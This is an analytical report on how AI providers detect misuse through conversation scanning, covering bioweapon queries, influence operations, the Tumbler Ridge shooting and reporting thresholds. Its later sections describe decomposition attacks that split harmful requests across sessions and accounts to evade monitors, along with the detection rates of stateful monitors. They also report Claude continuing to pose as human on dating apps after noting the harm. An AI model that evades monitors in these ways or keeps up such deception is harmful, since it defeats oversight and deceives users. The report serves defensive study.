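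It is also hard to argue that the bans prevented much harm. Steph Guerra of the research organisation RAND said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" by AI in biology. A scientist with a laboratory, colleagues and access to live viruses also needs a chatbot less than a beginner does.

### Poison questions at OpenAI and a plot in India

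Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published a comparable biological case of its own, and no government appears to have confirmed that scanning by a chatbot company stopped a biological attack. Most of what is known about OpenAI comes from the press. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of 25 July, which found that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons. Experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate".

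OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons. It banned the users but didn't notify the authorities, which it said it does when it considers a danger credible and real. This implies that it didn't consider any of these hundreds of people a credible danger. It may have been right, since people ask about poisons out of curiosity, to write fiction or to test the chatbot, but nobody outside the company can check.

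*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) notes that the Journal doesn't fully explain how OpenAI detected the questions, but the users it identified had already received answers from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes monitors meant to block unsafe replies about biology, but they evidently missed some dangerous answers in these cases. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, employees kept finding problematic responses after GPT-5's release in 2025, and OpenAI still lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. Earlier, in June 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted the company's view that biology safeguards needed "near perfection".

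The closest thing to a confirmed case of a would-be attacker using a chatbot comes from India. In November 2025, police in Gujarat arrested a doctor they accused of preparing the poison ricin for the Islamic State. *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), an assessment by the security firm Indago, found that the doctor had used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and where to get them. An Indian investigator gave the New York Times a similar account, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. Investigators concluded that the doctor had not yet isolated any ricin, according to Alexe's *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (2026).

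The police were acting on a tip-off. Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat ATS foils Hyderabad doctor’s bio-terror plot disguised as business trip* (2025) reports that they stopped the doctor's car, found weapons, and became suspicious of a large quantity of castor seeds, the source of ricin. It isn't known whether OpenAI's systems flagged any of the doctor's questions. If the doctor asked only about ordinary materials and suppliers, a classifier may have had little to detect.

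## Has scanning caught influence operations?

AI companies have caught many influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. The companies seldom credit automated detection with finding these operations. Most of the operations had reached few real people. The chats have revealed much about how such campaigns work, but a ban usually takes away the operators' writing tool and leaves their social media accounts in place.

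### Why the text looks innocent

Someone who asks a chatbot for ten short comments in favour of cheaper electricity might be a campaign volunteer who will offer them to supporters, or a covert operator who will post them from ten fake accounts. The request and the answer could be identical in both cases. The deception happens later, on social media, where the chatbot's provider can't see it.

Anthropic banned a user in Kenya who had Claude write political tweets and advertisements for shops using the same template. The political tweets came in batches of exactly 50, and many praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The user's prompts asked for tweets that looked like spontaneous comments from the public. That was a clue to an influence operation, but advertisers also ask for copy that sounds natural.

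The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* places much of this activity in a "gray zone", where a request to translate a text or build a website may be innocent or abusive depending on context. A classifier that flagged every request for partisan comments would mostly catch ordinary campaigners.

Investigators therefore search the internet for text that the chatbot wrote and check who posted it. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Chinese network that spread a video falsely accusing a Pakistani activist of appearing in a pornographic film. OpenAI saw the network generate 220 comments about the video. The video had 199 comments on TikTok, so ChatGPT probably wrote most of the comments that appeared to come from the public.

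This kind of matching works only if the provider still has the chatbot's output and the operators publish it mostly unchanged. Some operators now remove the long dashes that readers associate with AI. In Bangladesh, one person working alone turned Claude's text into videos for livestreams, and Anthropic could not identify all the channels that showed them.

Operators can also reveal what they are doing in the chat. The Bangladeshi user's program was called "fake_news_3.py". Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic but told Claude which state institutions they worked for. The Chinese network had ChatGPT write a performance review of its own operation, including the steps for maintaining its accounts. A classifier could recognise such details much more easily than the propaganda, and nobody watching social media would see them. That is a good reason to scan what people write,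 if scanning is how the companies find such users.

### What first drew the companies' attention

Five reports describe 22 influence cases in total: the two 2025 reports, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), and Anthropic's September 2026 report. The companies chose which cases to report, so these may not be typical.

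| What the company credits | OpenAI (13 cases) | Anthropic (9 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| A tip from outside | 2 | 2 |
| "Internal detections" | 0 | 2 |
| An investigation, without explaining what started it | 1 | 5 |
| Nothing | 10 | 0 |

Only the two "internal detections" sound automated. One led Anthropic to a Turkish company that sold an election-manipulation platform for use in Malaysia, with about a thousand fake accounts on X. The other led to four users who wrote for Russian state media. Anthropic doesn't explain whether a classifier scanned their messages or another system flagged something odd about their accounts.

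In June 2025, OpenAI credited its "scaled cyber abuse detection process" with finding a malware developer who opened a new account for each conversation, but it credits no such process with finding any of the 13 influence cases. People may have found them all, or OpenAI may prefer not to tell operators what its systems look for.

The four tips came from organisations that had noticed something elsewhere, so a targeted search was enough to find the four cases. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave OpenAI two of the tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a research group that investigates the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner, led Anthropic to a propagandist in the Central African Republic. OpenAI's tip about users who had returned to ChatGPT after a ban led Anthropic to the Kenyan user.

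None of the reports clearly shows that a match with public posts was the trigger, but it could have been in at least one case. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites, which published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anyone comparing the sites could have noticed this without seeing any chats. Anthropic says only that it found the agency's account through "ongoing investigations" in the region.

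### The user who reported on "cyber special operations"

OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. Takaichi had criticised human rights abuses in Inner Mongolia. The plan included posting negative comments from fake accounts and posing as foreign residents to complain to Japanese politicians.

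ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report listed hashtags the operators claimed to have launched, including one meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for that hashtag and found a small number of posts on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot, some from accounts created that October. OpenAI's models did not appear to have written any of the posts.

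The user had also asked ChatGPT to edit regular reports on a much larger effort, which the reports called "cyber special operations". They described 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, thousands of fake accounts, and more than 100 tactics for silencing critics of the Chinese government. In one operation, people posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident. According to the reports, the teams ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers, where no outside company could scan what they typed.

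The user may have exaggerated, since the reports were meant for superiors, and OpenAI couldn't verify all of them. But some details matched public evidence. The user described a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, and the broadcaster Voice of America had reported in 2023 that false news of Jie's death was spreading online with pictures of gravestones. The user also mentioned a website that OpenAI had already linked to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence operation, in May 2024.

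ChatGPT's refusal to help didn't stop the campaign. The user still had access about two weeks later, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it had missed the refused request or was already watching the account, or what led it to investigate. A targeted search might have worked, because investigators who already knew the website's name could have looked for it in stored chats. The campaign against Takaichi was new, and OpenAI learned of its hashtags from the user's messages. Public posts then helped connect it to older operations, because an X account that used one of the hashtags had insulted a Chinese dissident and a human rights group in January 2025.

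### How many people the campaigns reached

Both companies rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. In Category 1, the material stays on one platform and few real people pick it up. Category 2 operations use several platforms, still with little sign of a real audience. Category 3 operations reach several communities on several platforms, and Category 4 operations get into mainstream media. The companies rated 20 of the 22 cases:

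| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 |

Many of the audiences were tiny. A marketing company in the Philippines posted thousands of comments about national politics, and none of those OpenAI found had more than nine replies, likes or shares. In the campaign against Takaichi, the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views. According to one of the Chinese user's reports, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, or 0.3%, had drawn over 300 shares or comments. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, an independent study, also describes AI-assisted operations that mass-produce poor material and get almost no visible engagement.

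These ratings are estimates and can be too high. OpenAI had put a Russian operation called Stop News in Category 3, partly because British websites seemed to be its partners. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2 after the French agency VIGINUM and other researchers found that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add their articles to the sites without the owners' knowledge.

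In another Russian case, a user linked to the Rybar network, which has about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Six different X accounts each posted one. The most successful tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the follower counts probably mattered more than the AI text in attracting readers. If so, cutting off the operators' access to ChatGPT would have removed the less important part of the operation.

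The three Category 4 cases involved established outlets. Regional news sites in Argentina published articles defending an alleged Russian cult leader, and African sites ran pieces by "Dr Manuel Godsin", who doesn't seem to exist. A radio station in the Central African Republic broadcast pro-Russian material every day.

The two operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, used the same route but aren't included in the count of triggers above. In the first, Russians used a fake persona called Mia Clark to run a research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, and that some of their claims spread far enough to draw official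 denials. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the operation in Category 5, its first case at that level.

In the second, Iranians invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes. Their AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little attention. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that, across the campaigns OpenAI examined, stories in established media appeared to reach more people than posts from fake accounts.

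An official denial shows that a claim reached someone important, but not that the public believed it. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign propaganda, but is uncertain whether the campaigns change public opinion.

Audience size is also a poor measure of harm when the target is one person. Anthropic gave only a Category 2 rating to an operation linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK. Its members had Claude imitate a real activist, using about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts, and hold live conversations with the activist's contacts. They then compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Such messages can be dangerous even if very few people see them. The same is true of the Chinese campaigns against dissidents. According to the user's reports, some of those dissidents stopped posting.

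### What a ban prevents

Anthropic argues that it can often disrupt an operation before it launches, because operators plan their campaigns and write their material on Claude first. That would be an advantage over social media companies, which usually see posts only once they are circulating. But in all nine of Anthropic's September cases, at least some related material was already public.

Anthropic says it stopped the French agency "early", before the network had found a real audience. By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It was active by 11 September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations disrupted from December onwards, so it ran for at least eleven weeks before Anthropic stopped it. The delay mattered more in Moldova, where a former editor at the Russian state outlet Sputnik spread false claims about the president before the election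 of 28 September 2025. Since the report's coverage starts in December, that ban came at least two months after the vote.

Banned operators often come back. The Philippine company tried several times to return to ChatGPT. An Iranian operation known as STORM-2035 and the Russian operators of Stop News returned after bans in 2024, and OpenAI removed them again. Others carry on without the chatbot. The news site Philstar.com found part of a Chinese network still posting on X after OpenAI had banned its ChatGPT accounts.

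Operators can also switch easily to another model. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an operation that OpenAI linked to people it had banned from ChatGPT the year before. A Russian user who wrote about African politics with ChatGPT also appears to have made images with Gemini. Short political comments don't require a very capable model, so an operator loses much less by switching than a hacker might.

Still, the bans may have had some effect. When STORM-2035 returned, it posted its comments only on X, though it had previously also used Instagram and several websites. Its typical tweets had between 150 and 350 views and no likes. Stop News used far fewer AI images after Meta and OpenAI exposed it. Both groups may have changed their methods to avoid detection, but doing so takes time and limits what they can do.

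Exposing an operation probably does more good than the ban itself, because it helps others act against the parts that don't depend on AI. Meta removed the Facebook pages behind the articles on African politics. In the case that OpenAI published in August 2026, the company was investigating AI-generated social media posts, and the articles they promoted led it to the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank promoted by Russian users. ChatGPT had written none of the articles on the institute's site. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

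The Russian operation in Latin America is the hardest test of what a ban achieves. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it to create campaign material. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes how they impersonated officials and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda. They could do most of that without a chatbot. A ban forces them to write their reports some other way, and if they switch to a model that runs on their own computers, OpenAI won't see those reports.

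## What happens after a conversation is flagged?

A flag can't protect anyone until someone at the company decides what to do about it. The best-documented example is the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The case involved violence rather than biological, cyber or influence misuse, but the public record covers each step between the flag and the attack. OpenAI has also confirmed that the process began with an automated flag, which providers rarely do.

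### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account over conversations involving gun violence. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the account then went to human reviewers. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police.

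OpenAI banned the account, but its staff disagreed about whether to notify the police. Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that some employees urged the company's leaders to do so. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI decided it had not found "credible and imminent planning" and made no report.

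Van Rootselaar also used a second account, which OpenAI failed to detect. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public, and gave it to the police. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April for not alerting the police to the first account. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

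### Where the process failed

The scanning flagged a future killer among hundreds of millions of users about eight months before the attack, but the response to the flag failed.

The reporting threshold was badly suited to an attack that was months away. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* quotes the company's earlier policy, which allowed a report if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Reviewers could have applied that rule correctly in June and still not reported someone who would kill the following February.

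O’Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account. OpenAI had begun revising the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so it may have had the new ones before the shooting but not applied them to accounts it had already banned. The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* reports that the minister later asked the company to apply the new criteria to the past year's flags. Altman said reassessments were already under way.

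The ban was also a weak remedy. Losing an account hinders a hacker who relies on a chatbot to write code, but a person doesn't need a chatbot to fire a gun. After a ban, the provider also can't monitor the user unless it recognises them on another account. OpenAI says most enforcement happens directly between the company and the user, so people who might be able to intervene never hear about it.

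OpenAI already had a system for detecting banned users who returned, but it missed the shooter's second account. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company has said in court that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI cites these figures to defend the chatbot's behaviour, but that many refusals are also a warning sign. It is unclear how many came from each account. If a large share came from the second, OpenAI could have flagged that account by its content, without knowing who the user was.

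### The argument against hindsight

The danger is much easier to see now than it was in June 2025. People write to chatbots about guns and killing because they are working on a novel, following the news, angry, or in despair. When reviewers decide not to report such a person and nothing happens, the public never hears about it. OpenAI hasn't published the number of these cases, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often a similar flag comes before an attack.

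Suppose that a chatbot has 500 million users, and that each year one in 100,000 writes something alarming enough for staff to debate calling the police. That makes 5,000 people. If five of them would go on to attack someone, reporting all 5,000 would send the police to 999 harmless people for every dangerous one. Some of the harmless people would be in a mental health crisis, when a visit from armed officers can be dangerous. The police would receive about 14 reports a day, and might soon stop treating them as urgent.

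These numbers are invented, and they apply to a stronger demand than the families need to make. The plaintiffs say that two people had read the conversations and both wanted to call the police. Recommendations like theirs are presumably much rarer than flags, and much more likely to be right. It would be most useful to know how many times OpenAI overruled reviewers who recommended a report, and what the users in those cases did afterwards.

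It is also uncertain what the police would have done with a report from OpenAI. According to CP24, they had already dealt with Van Rootselaar several times, and the authorities had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once, so a report might have added little. But it would have reached people who knew much more about her than the reviewers did and who could have judged whether the messages fitted a pattern. A report is most valuable when the police can combine it with evidence that the provider doesn't have.

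### What OpenAI does now

OpenAI promised Canada that it would give the police a direct contact, improve its detection of returning users and regularly reassess the thresholds in its automated systems. It has since added responses that fall between doing nothing and calling the police. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. These alerts can reach someone who knows the user without involving the police, but only if the family has linked the accounts.

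On 30 October, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day. That is a small burden for the world's police forces. But *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company doesn't say how many led to arrests or charges, which countries received them, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. If one correct report justifies ten wrongful ones, as in the earlier example, about 19 in every 200 would have to be correct, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that many are.

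OpenAI says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and links to two news reports in support. One is about a farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His detention therefore began around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the quarter it was reporting on. The other report is about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

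The farmer's lawyer says the farmer is not guilty, and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal, because they might show that the farmer was using ChatGPT to write a story, or that the chatbot encouraged an angry person to go further.

The case of a former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida is better documented. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese article citing USA Today, reports that he told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. According to 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), OpenAI's automated system flagged the messages, and the company reported him to the FBI after human review. In May 2026, federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages, again without ChatGPT's replies. An officer who read them saw repeated rehearsal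 and planning rather than vague venting.

Officers checked on the woman and learned that he had been harassing her by phone, text and social media. They arrested him, and in August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and making written threats to kill. He received eight years' probation and no prison sentence.

This is good evidence that scanning can expose a threat to a particular person. In some of the chats, the man confirmed that the woman didn't know about his threats against her, so she could not have reported them. The police could also compare the chats with the messages on her phone, so the case depended much less on interpreting the chats alone. The case doesn't prove that OpenAI prevented a murder, because nobody knows whether he would have gone through with it.

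No chatbot company's report to the police has yet been publicly shown to be wrongful, although the Brazilian case might turn out to be. Photo scanning has produced a clear example of a wrongful report. In 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times that Google had flagged a father in San Francisco for pictures he had taken of his young son for a doctor. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account.

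### How the thresholds compare

OpenAI looks for an "imminent and credible risk" to others, while Anthropic says it will disclose limited information if it has a "good-faith belief" that this is necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property, according to the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*. Anthropic's standard, as written, is broader because it covers property and doesn't mention imminence. It also gives users less idea of what would lead to a report. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) identifies two reports to the police within six weeks, one about a user who allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive, and criticises the company for publishing no threshold for either.

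Google's general policy on government requests allows it to give an agency information if it reasonably believes that this can prevent a death or serious physical harm. Google doesn't appear to have published a separate threshold for Gemini or a count of Gemini users it has reported.

The policy's wording may matter less than who applies it. If the plaintiffs are right, two reviewers and the people who overruled them read the same conversations under the same policy and reached opposite conclusions.

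### What the law requires

US law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, but doesn't require them to search for it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which reviews them and sends them on to the police. OpenAI explains that several reports can concern the same user or image, so its totals overstate the number of offenders. A reporting duty is easier to apply to images than to threats, because possessing the image is already a crime, whereas a reviewer who reads a violent message has to guess what the user will do next.

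Federal law imposes no comparable duty to report planned violence. The Stored Communications Act lets companies disclose messages in an emergency but doesn't require them to. AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) describes this as a growing regulatory gap, because users may tell chatbots about planned violence when no one has a clear legal obligation to report it.

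Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team two weeks after the shooting and threatened to legislate if the company didn't quickly improve its protocols (Carrier Management, 2026). Two earlier attempts to pass an online harms law had failed. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) opposed a rush towards compulsory reporting and called for companies to be more open about their practices instead. Openness would at least supply the missing figures on flags and outcomes, which legislators would need to choose a sensible reporting threshold.

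European Union law already imposes a broader duty. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they become aware of information that raises a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. "Suspicion" is a lower bar than OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk", so the duty might have covered the Tumbler Ridge account. It is less clear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting. OpenAI published its *Transparency Report 2025* under the same Act, so the company accepts that the Act applies to at least some of what it does.

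### The lawsuits

American courts may settle the question before legislators do. By November 2026, OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits in California over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, filed by victims' families, survivors, the local school district and the government of British Columbia. Thirty of these were announced around the start of September. Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

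OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, saying they involve local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account was based in California.

The main dispute is whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a role similar to a therapist's for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. In a new request to dismiss the cases, OpenAI repeated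 on 7 December that it had no duty to warn the police.

A ruling against OpenAI could change how companies scan. Because OpenAI's system flagged the account and its staff read the conversations, the plaintiffs can argue that the company ignored a warning. They could not make that argument against a company that had never looked. If liability depends on what reviewers have seen, a company can protect itself by reporting almost every user its reviewers worry about, or by having them read fewer conversations. A law could prevent the second outcome by also requiring companies to scan, but bulk scanning would then no longer be voluntary.

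OpenAI also tried to keep the shooter's conversations sealed. In early December, a federal judge refused the request and allowed only narrow redactions, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) and Bot Mutiny. Once the conversations are public, outsiders can judge how clear the warning was in June 2025.

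## Does storing conversations catch what instant scanning misses?

Storing conversations can reveal misuse that instant scanning misses, because some harmful projects consist of requests that each look innocent. Researchers have demonstrated this in tests, and Anthropic gave this as its main reason for storing more of its business customers' data starting in June 2026. But Anthropic hasn't published any figures on what the extra storage caught, and after twelve weeks it exempted some of those customers.

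A system that checks each exchange and then immediately deletes it can still read the whole current conversation, because the model needs the earlier messages to answer the latest one. But it can't connect one conversation with a later one, or one account with another.

Suppose a harmful project has four parts, and one harmless user in 1,000 asks about each part in a given month. A single request reveals little about the person who sent it. If people's interests were unrelated, only one harmless user in a trillion would ask about all four parts, so the combination would be very strong evidence. But people's interests are related. If a tenth of the harmless users who ask about one part are engineers who need the other three as well, one harmless user in 10,000 fits the pattern, which is 10,000 people on a service with 100 million users. Connecting requests makes detection much easier, but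 it doesn't remove the base-rate problem.

### Operations built from ordinary requests

In April 2026, a Chinese app studio was using Claude to pose as people on a network of more than 20 dating apps. Anthropic found over 4,700 of these personas, which talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks and produced about 2.36 million messages. The studio advertised the apps as fully human and charged users to keep chatting. Its instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic says the charges and the deception "were not visible from inside any exchange".

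That is slightly too strong, because the studio's prompt told the personas never to admit that they were automated, and in a few exchanges Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning before continuing in character. Still, a companion app whose users know they are talking to a machine might give its personas similar instructions. The pattern was much clearer across exchanges, where thousands of personas moved through the same fixed stages of conversation. The studio had also used Claude to build the apps, so its coding sessions might have supplied the missing context. Anthropic doesn't explain how it found the studio. Most of the accounts came through Chinese proxy networks, which Anthropic's checks for account abuse often catch, so it may not have needed the messages to find them.

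In the other case, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong who could supply European goods, and to draft requests for quotes and tender documents. The manager wanted goods including German magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, and oxygen systems for aircrew. Anthropic considers this kind of activity particularly hard to identify because each request seems "individually mundane".

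Most of the requests were mundane, but the manager also had Claude write briefings that described the scheme as a way to evade European trade controls. A classifier with a suitable policy could have flagged one of those briefings without seeing the other requests. Investigators could then have used stored records to reread the ordinary requests and work out what the manager was buying and for whom.

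A better argument for storage is that some users deliberately split up their work. An Iranian malware developer spread activity across 16 single-user organisations registered on Claude. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the developer broke the work into smaller sessions. A group in Yemen writing missile guidance software also divided its work so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Before Anthropic banned the group, it had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

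### Do monitors with a memory work better?

In January 2025, someone blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel after asking ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues use the case in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025) to argue that safety tests should look beyond single questions. They collected 50 biology questions that well-guarded models refuse and weak models can't answer. A weak model then broke each question into innocent-looking parts, asked a stronger model about them and combined the answers. GPT-5 refused nearly all the questions when asked directly, so it answered 1% correctly, but the weak model got 51% right with GPT-5's help.

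The researchers measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A detector that judged prompts one at a time scored 0.76 on the parts, even after special training, compared with 0.89 on jailbreaks. The researchers then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a language model judge them together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small one. Storing prompts apparently helps little without a capable model to interpret them. An attacker could still raise the false positive rate considerably by mixing in many harmless requests.

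That design assumes that the provider can trace all of a person's requests to one user. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) looked for attacks spread over many accounts. They built a system in which one AI agent divides a hacking task among several others, each of which receives only what looks like routine engineering work. An ordinary monitor caught this about a fifth of the time, but it caught nearly all the attacks that split a task within a single conversation. Storing conversations therefore helps most when the parts are in separate conversations.

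The researchers' own monitor scores each request in the usual way. It also converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses this to group it with similar requests from all users. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious excerpts together and decides whether they belong to one attack. The researchers hid attacks in harmless traffic and compared the two monitors:

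| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor that links accounts | Monitor that checks one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.1–87.2% of attacks caught, 2.35–3.09% false positives | 75.0% caught, 2.72% false positives |
| 100, stricter setting | 65.8% caught, 1.47% false positives | 55% caught, 1.47% false positives |
| 100, looser setting | 85.0% caught, 4.30% false positives | 85.0% caught, 9.01% false positives |

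The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. Six people who fully understood how it worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. To the researchers' surprise, the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse variants of the same trick in different accounts.

These gains are useful but modest, and the test was much easier than real traffic would be. About one conversation in 100 was harmful, compared with one in 10 million in the earlier example, and the researchers report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. On a service with a billion conversations a day, a false positive rate of 1.47% would cause wrongful refusals in almost 15 million of them. A provider would probably have to use such a monitor to rank cases for investigators, not to refuse requests.

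Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, tested a system that uses no information about users. For every request, it stores two lists of numbers and its decision to allow or block. The first list represents the request's literal meaning. The second comes from a program trained to produce similar lists for parts of the same harmful project, even when they concern different subjects. If a new request is nearly identical to an old one, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise, it blocks the request if its second list is very similar to that of any earlier request.

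TwinGate caught at least one part of more than 76% of harmful projects, while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In one test, attackers received fewer than two answers on average before the first block. But the researchers took the harmful projects from public test sets and had language models split them into parts, so a real attacker's requests might be harder to connect.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that if a provider can't tell which accounts belong to the same user, even a complete history won't let it stop a persistent attacker without also blocking many harmless requests. The provider therefore needs other evidence, such as reliable identity checks. Resellers and stolen keys create this problem in practice, because they combine different people's requests in one account and spread one person's requests over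 several.

### The 30-day rule and the retreat from it

On 2 April 2026, Anthropic said it had completed an internal report on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards. When it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, it began requiring all prompts and responses on these models to be stored for 30 days, including those of customers with zero data retention (ZDR).

Anthropic said that some attacks become visible only across several requests, such as a jailbreak attempt in which someone resubmits the same prompt with small changes until a version gets through. It also mentioned espionage and data extortion campaigns. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* quotes another reason from the June announcement, that the data would help Anthropic "identify and reduce false positives".

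In return, Anthropic promised to restrict and log staff access, to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train new models on it. Its original help page quoted endorsements from the security chiefs of the software company Databricks and the payments company Stripe.

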